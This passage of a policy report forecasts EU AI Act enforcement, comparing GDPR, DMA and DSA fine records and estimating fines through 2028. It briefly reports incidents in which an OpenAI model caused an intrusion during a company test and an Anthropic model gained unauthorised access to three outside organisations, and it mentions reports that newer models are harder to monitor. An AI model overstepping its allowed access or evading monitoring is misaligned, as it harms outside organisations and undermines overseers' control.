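Scannell and the Commission disagree about what brings a model under the Act. Scannell says the company has to offer the model to somebody, while the Commission says an effect on the market can be enough. Scannell's reading fits the wording better, because a company that loses control of a model hasn't offered it to anyone. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, because exempting a test makes little sense once it has harmed outsiders. The EU's Court of Justice read a technology law broadly in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, so the Commission's argument has some chance of succeeding.

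The exemption may also apply differently to the two models. Arnold and Llerena describe only one as unreleased, but Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models were on the EU market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exemption would be much harder to apply to it, because the definition excludes models only until they reach the market.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI told the Office and the public at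 about the same time.

Besides OpenAI's case, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and asked formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

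The Office's expert panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. If so, any forecast based on known incidents would start from too low a figure, much as the Commission's 2012 forecast of data breaches did.

The case also shows that forecasters can miss an entire kind of enforcement, as those who counted data breaches did with the GDPR. Anyone counting only the models on sale in Europe would have missed the first big dispute under the AI Act, because it began during a company's own test.

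### The delay to the high-risk rules

The Act's timetable was a forecast that companies and regulators could be ready by its dates. That forecast was wrong for high-risk AI. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

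It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit checks, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It also postponed, by 12 months, the rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amending law widened the AI Office's enforcement role. The law also added bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A forecast that "the AI Act will be delayed" would therefore have been right about the rules for a hospital's diagnostic software but wrong about the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind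 ChatGPT.

Anyone who predicted the delay after 19 November 2025 deserves little credit, because the Commission publicly proposed it that day. An earlier forecaster could have looked at how well governments were keeping to the timetable. Member states had to name a single point of contact for the Act by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026. The New York Times also reported that worries about European competitiveness had slowed the Act. Critics of the GDPR made similar arguments, but it applied from the date set in its text.

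Companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 learned only days beforehand that they had until December 2027. The delay also postpones an answer to the 2021 dispute among the Commission, the Center for Data Innovation and CEPS, which was mainly about the cost of the high-risk rules. Most companies won't have a full year of those costs to report until the end of 2028.

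## Using the GDPR record to forecast AI rules

The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone yet, so a forecast of its fines has to start from another law's record. The GDPR is the obvious choice because it applies to the same companies and also ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. But the AI Act differs enough from the GDPR that forecasters would go wrong by copying some of the GDPR's numbers.

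### How similar the two laws are

| | GDPR | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Millions | A few dozen providers |
| Enforcer | National authorities, one of which leads each cross-border case | The AI Office |
| Duties | Many come from the 1995 directive | Mostly new, with a voluntary code that explains them |
| Regulator's staff | 295 in Ireland alone | 145, including 72 on safety or compliance |
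| Technical change | Rules apply to any technology | The main threshold depends on how developers now train models |
| Political pressure | Heavy lobbying over the draft | Lobbying, and threats of retaliation from the US president |

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, thought the difference between the duties in the GDPR and the AI Act would matter most. The GDPR gives people rights over their data, so a regulator can punish an AI company by showing that it trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. The AI Act sets duties according to risk. The draft that Wolff and colleagues studied let companies largely define their own standards for reducing risk, and left unclear what a regulator would have to prove to show that a company had done too little. They suggested that regulators might therefore keep using the GDPR against AI companies and leave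 the AI Act largely "symbolic".

So far the evidence is mixed. Regulators did turn to older laws first. Italy used the GDPR against OpenAI. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, over sexualised images linked to its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the AI Office sent its first formal requests within three weeks of getting its powers, which suggests that the AI Act is more than symbolic.

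Wolff and colleagues also noticed that many of the largest early GDPR fines were for data breaches, which regulators could already punish under the old directive. The two largest fines for transferring data abroad, against Meta and TikTok, have since exceeded those, but the directive restricted such transfers too. Their broader point that regulators start with rules they know therefore still holds. The AI Office will probably start by enforcing duties that are easy to check, such as answering its questions or publishing a summary of training data.

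One less successful forecast of how the GDPR would treat AI was that companies could hardly ever rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training general-purpose models. The European Data Protection Board accepted that basis later in the year the forecast was made.

Zhou's *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on who enforces the law. Under the GDPR, national authorities disagreed even about basic questions. The Irish regulator's draft decision would have let Meta treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, but the Board overruled it. Authorities also measured companies' turnover differently. Ireland used Twitter's annual report, while Norway estimated the dating app Grindr's revenue from online articles. Some experts had wanted central enforcement for AI from the start, including speakers at a 2022 meeting summarised in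 Michelakaki's *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*.

Having a single AI Office enforce the model rules would remove the disputes between countries that delayed some GDPR cases. But one office can still treat two companies differently or change its approach under a new commissioner, so Zhou goes a little too far in concluding that it leaves no room for inconsistent enforcement.

National authorities will still enforce most of the rules for high-risk AI, so the GDPR is a much closer comparison there. Unlike the GDPR, those rules don't provide for a lead authority in cross-border cases. Spain has set up a single authority, while Finland proposed ten. A forecaster could reasonably expect enforcement to be as inconsistent as it has been under the GDPR, perhaps more so.

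Technical change makes any comparison less reliable. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament leading work on the AI Act, told Reuters in early 2023 that he didn't expect the law to cover generative AI in depth. By December, negotiators had agreed on extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. An outsider's forecast for 2028 should have a wide range, since even Tudorache was wrong about the law's contents within a year.

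There is also a good case for not using the GDPR's record on fines to forecast AI rules. Irish decisions account for more than half of the total amount fined, so the long delays and the tiny share collected largely reflect one regulator and one country's court procedure. The chance that a breach report leads to a fine, less than one in 300, is also useless for a law that covers a few dozen companies. The warnings about method, such as not treating the maximum fine as the likely one, are more widely useful because they don't depend on Ireland.

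### The Commission's own record

For numerical forecasts, the Commission's record under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better reference class (a set of similar past cases that gives a starting estimate) than the GDPR record. The Digital Markets Act bans specific practices by the largest platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that the AI Act also uses. The Commission enforces both laws centrally against these companies.

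| Law and company | Duties began | Result | Time from duty to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Apple | March 2024 | €500 million fine, 2025 | At most 21 months |
| Digital Markets Act, Meta | March 2024 | €200 million fine, 2025 | At most 21 months |
| Digital Markets Act, Google | March 2024 | Fines of €460 million and €430 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| DSA, X | August 2023 | First decision finding a breach, December 2025 | About 27 months |
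| DSA, AliExpress | August 2023 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Almost 35 months |
| DSA, Meta | August 2023 | Preliminary finding on scam advertisements, December 2026 | 39 months, with no final decision |

The amounts of the Digital Markets Act fines come from Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The AliExpress fine was the largest under the Digital Services Act at the time (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

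These cases took far less time than Ireland's six or seven years, but the fines were small compared with the maximum. Google's €460 million fine was 0.13% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet (Rijo 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). The Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%, so Google's fine was about 1.3% of the maximum. Based on Zhou's revenue figure for 2023, Meta's €200 million fine was about 1.6% of the maximum. Ireland's regulator was slower but fined Meta more heavily. Its €1.2 billion fine was about 1% of the same revenue, or a quarter of what the GDPR allows.

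The DSA is probably a closer guide than the DMA to the AI Act's extra duties for the most advanced models. In the search case, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) applies a fairly precise ban on ranking a company's own services above competitors'. In the scam case, described in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission has to show that Meta assessed a risk badly and did too little about it. The Commission opened that case in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach even a preliminary finding, which fits Wolff and colleagues' view that weak risk reduction is harder to prove.

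A platform can also end a DSA case without a fine by making binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the AI Act gives providers of the most advanced models a similar option. Companies can also go to court over whether the strictest rules apply to them. Amazon and Zalando both lost such challenges under the DSA and have appealed. A provider whose model is close to the AI Act's computing threshold might bring a similar challenge.

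American pressure has not stopped the Commission from imposing fines. It fined Google while the United States was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the fine would have been larger without that pressure.

### An illustrative estimate of fines by the end of 2028

The estimate below covers fines under the AI Act on providers of general-purpose models. It multiplies five inputs:

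expected fines = providers × chance of a case × chance of a fine by then × average maximum × share of the maximum

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers in scope | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Chance of a formal case against each provider | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that a case leads to a fine by the end of 2028 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average maximum fine | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
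| Fine as a share of the maximum | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Expected total | €2 million | €95 million | €3 billion |

The number of providers starts from the 30 or so companies that received requests in August 2026. It rises in the other columns because some providers got no request and more developers will start selling models in Europe.

The low figure for the chance of a case is based on the assumption that the Office will mostly talk to companies. A Commission official told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue". According to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026), it also expects to begin with problems that all providers share, such as safety and security. That may lead to general guidance before any case against one company. The Office is also short of staff. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160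 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The high figure of 30% is lower than the share of companies fined under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission named six companies under that law in September 2023 and had fined three of them by July 2026. But all six were very large, and many AI providers are small. The Office does have good ways to find violations. It can interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

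The chance of a fine by the deadline depends mostly on whether the Office has time to finish a case. The Office has 29 months between August 2026 and the end of 2028, and Google's fines came 28 months after its duties began. A case opened in late 2027 would probably not finish in time, so the middle figure is only 30%. The high figure is for a scenario in which the Office opens most of its cases early and some concern simple failures, such as refusing to answer a request.

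The average maximum fine is a rough guess. It assumes four companies of about Alphabet's size, each with €350 billion in turnover and a maximum fine of €10.5 billion. The other 31 have an average turnover of €11 billion, so their average maximum fine is €330 million.

The share of the maximum fine that officials impose depends on whether they aim for a share of the legal limit or a share of turnover. If they aim for a share of the limit, the Google search case suggests about 1%. If they aim for a share of turnover, the same 0.13% of turnover would be about 4% of the AI Act's lower limit, which is 3% of turnover. The high figure of 25% comes from Ireland's largest fine on Meta.

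The middle column then gives

35 × 0.15 × 0.30 × €1.5 billion × 0.04 ≈ €95 million

Anyone who assumed that every provider would pay the maximum fine, as Oliver Wyman did for large British companies, would forecast €52.5 billion, about 550 times the middle estimate and 17 times the high one.

The range from €2 million to €3 billion is very wide, but it exaggerates the uncertainty because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. The high estimate for the number of providers is only 1.5 times the low one, while the high estimate for the share of the maximum fine is 25 times the low one. Research on how the Commission sets fines would therefore improve the forecast more than counting providers.

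The €95 million is an average, and the actual total will probably be far from it. With the middle inputs, a fine would be €420 million for one of the four giants and about €13 million for a typical smaller provider. If the cases are independent, there is an 83% chance that none of the giants pays anything by the end of 2028, and about a 50% chance that the total is €13 million or less, including a 20% chance that it is zero. The cases are not independent, since the same officials and politics affect all of them, so the chance of no fines is probably higher than 20%.

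The amount collected has to be estimated separately, and Ireland's tiny collection rate is a poor guide because an appeal to the EU's courts does not suspend a Commission fine. The company normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so the Commission is much more likely to get the money, though not necessarily sooner. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android in 2018. In 2022 a court reduced this to €4.125 billion, about 95% of the original, and Google lost its last appeal in July 2026. If the same share of the AI Act fines survived, about €90 million of the €95 million would remain, but some of it might not be final until the mid-2030s.

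### California, New York and South Korea

The same method gives much smaller totals for three other AI laws, because their maximum fines don't grow with a company's turnover.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose the law covers eight such developers, with the middle chances from the European estimate. A court has little reason to go far below a maximum that these companies could pay in minutes, so suppose that the average penalty is half of it:

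8 × 0.15 × 0.30 × $1 million × 0.5 = $180,000

Assuming the maximum penalty for one violation each would give $8 million. That is still 44 times too high, but no company would change its plans because of the difference. The number of violations matters more, because a court that counted every missed report separately could impose a much larger total penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general brings the cases, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers. The duties start a year later than California's, so a penalty by the end of 2028 should be less likely. Lowering the chance from 30% to 20% gives an estimate of $120,000 for first violations. Congress could also override both state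 laws, which would reduce both estimates to zero.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry enforces it and has promised companies at least a year without fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law covers many ordinary businesses that use AI in their products, so the number of firms matters more than it does in California. If the law covered 1,000 firms and 25 of them paid half the maximum, fines would total 375 million won, or about $250,000.

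Fines this small are unlikely to be the main reason a large developer obeys any of these laws. Forecasters of compliance should therefore look at other pressures, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and orders to change a product.

### Measuring concentration and late releases

The GDPR studies also suggest how to test forecasts that the AI Act will favour the largest providers. Researchers would need the number of providers, European customers' total spending on general-purpose models, and each provider's share of that spending. Shares alone can mislead. Facebook's share rose in May 2018 even though fewer websites used it. The figures should start well before August 2025, when these providers' first duties began, and continue for at least two years after August 2026. An early rise in concentration may be temporary, as most of the 2018 rise was.

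Finding a comparison group is difficult because providers sell the same models around the world. Small models well below the computing threshold are probably the least affected, because the heaviest duties don't apply to them. Researchers could check whether the biggest companies gained more market share among large models than among small ones, and whether that difference was greater in the EU than in, say, Japan. But if customers switched from a large model to a small one, the study would count them twice, as the venture capital studies may have done with investors' money.

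For late releases, the measure is the number of days between a model's release in the United States and in the EU, with separate dates for the public app and the version for developers. Britain is the best comparison group, because it has similar data protection rules but not the AI Act. If GovAI's figures for late or missing releases rose from 11% to 15% in the EU and from 7% to 8% in Britain, the estimated effect of the AI Act would be

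(15 − 11) − (8 − 7) = 3 percentage points

This estimate would be too low if companies held models back from the whole of Europe for simplicity. Some of the releases in GovAI's data came after the first duties began, so a careful study would use only the earlier ones as its baseline.

### Five questions to score later

Each question below has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The probabilities are rough judgements based on the estimates above.

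1. Will the Commission open a formal case against a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act by 31 December 2027? The answer is yes if the Commission publicly confirms a case against a named company. Requests for information don't count. Starting estimate: 70%.

2. Will the Commission fine such a provider under the AI Act by 31 December 2028? A fine for refusing to supply information counts, and so does a fine under appeal. Fines under other laws don't. This matters for OpenAI in particular, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the DSA in August 2026, as Peers notes, and that law's maximum is 6% of turnover. The middle inputs imply 80%, but the cases depend on one another and the Office is new. Starting estimate: 65%.

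3. What will those fines add up to by 31 December 2028? The answer is the sum of the amounts first announced, whatever the courts later decide. Starting estimate: a 50% chance of €15 million or less, and a 10% chance of more than €500 million.

4. Will at least 10% of the language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic release in the United States during 2027 reach the EU more than 14 days later, or not at all? The answer should follow GovAI's way of counting releases, as of 31 March 2028. If there are fewer than 20 releases, the question is void. GovAI's long-run figure of 11% included shorter delays, and it found none in early 2026. Starting estimate: 25%.

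5. Will a developer have to pay a civil penalty under California's SB 53 by 31 December 2027? A court judgment counts, and so does a settlement with the attorney general that includes a penalty. Starting estimate: 15%.
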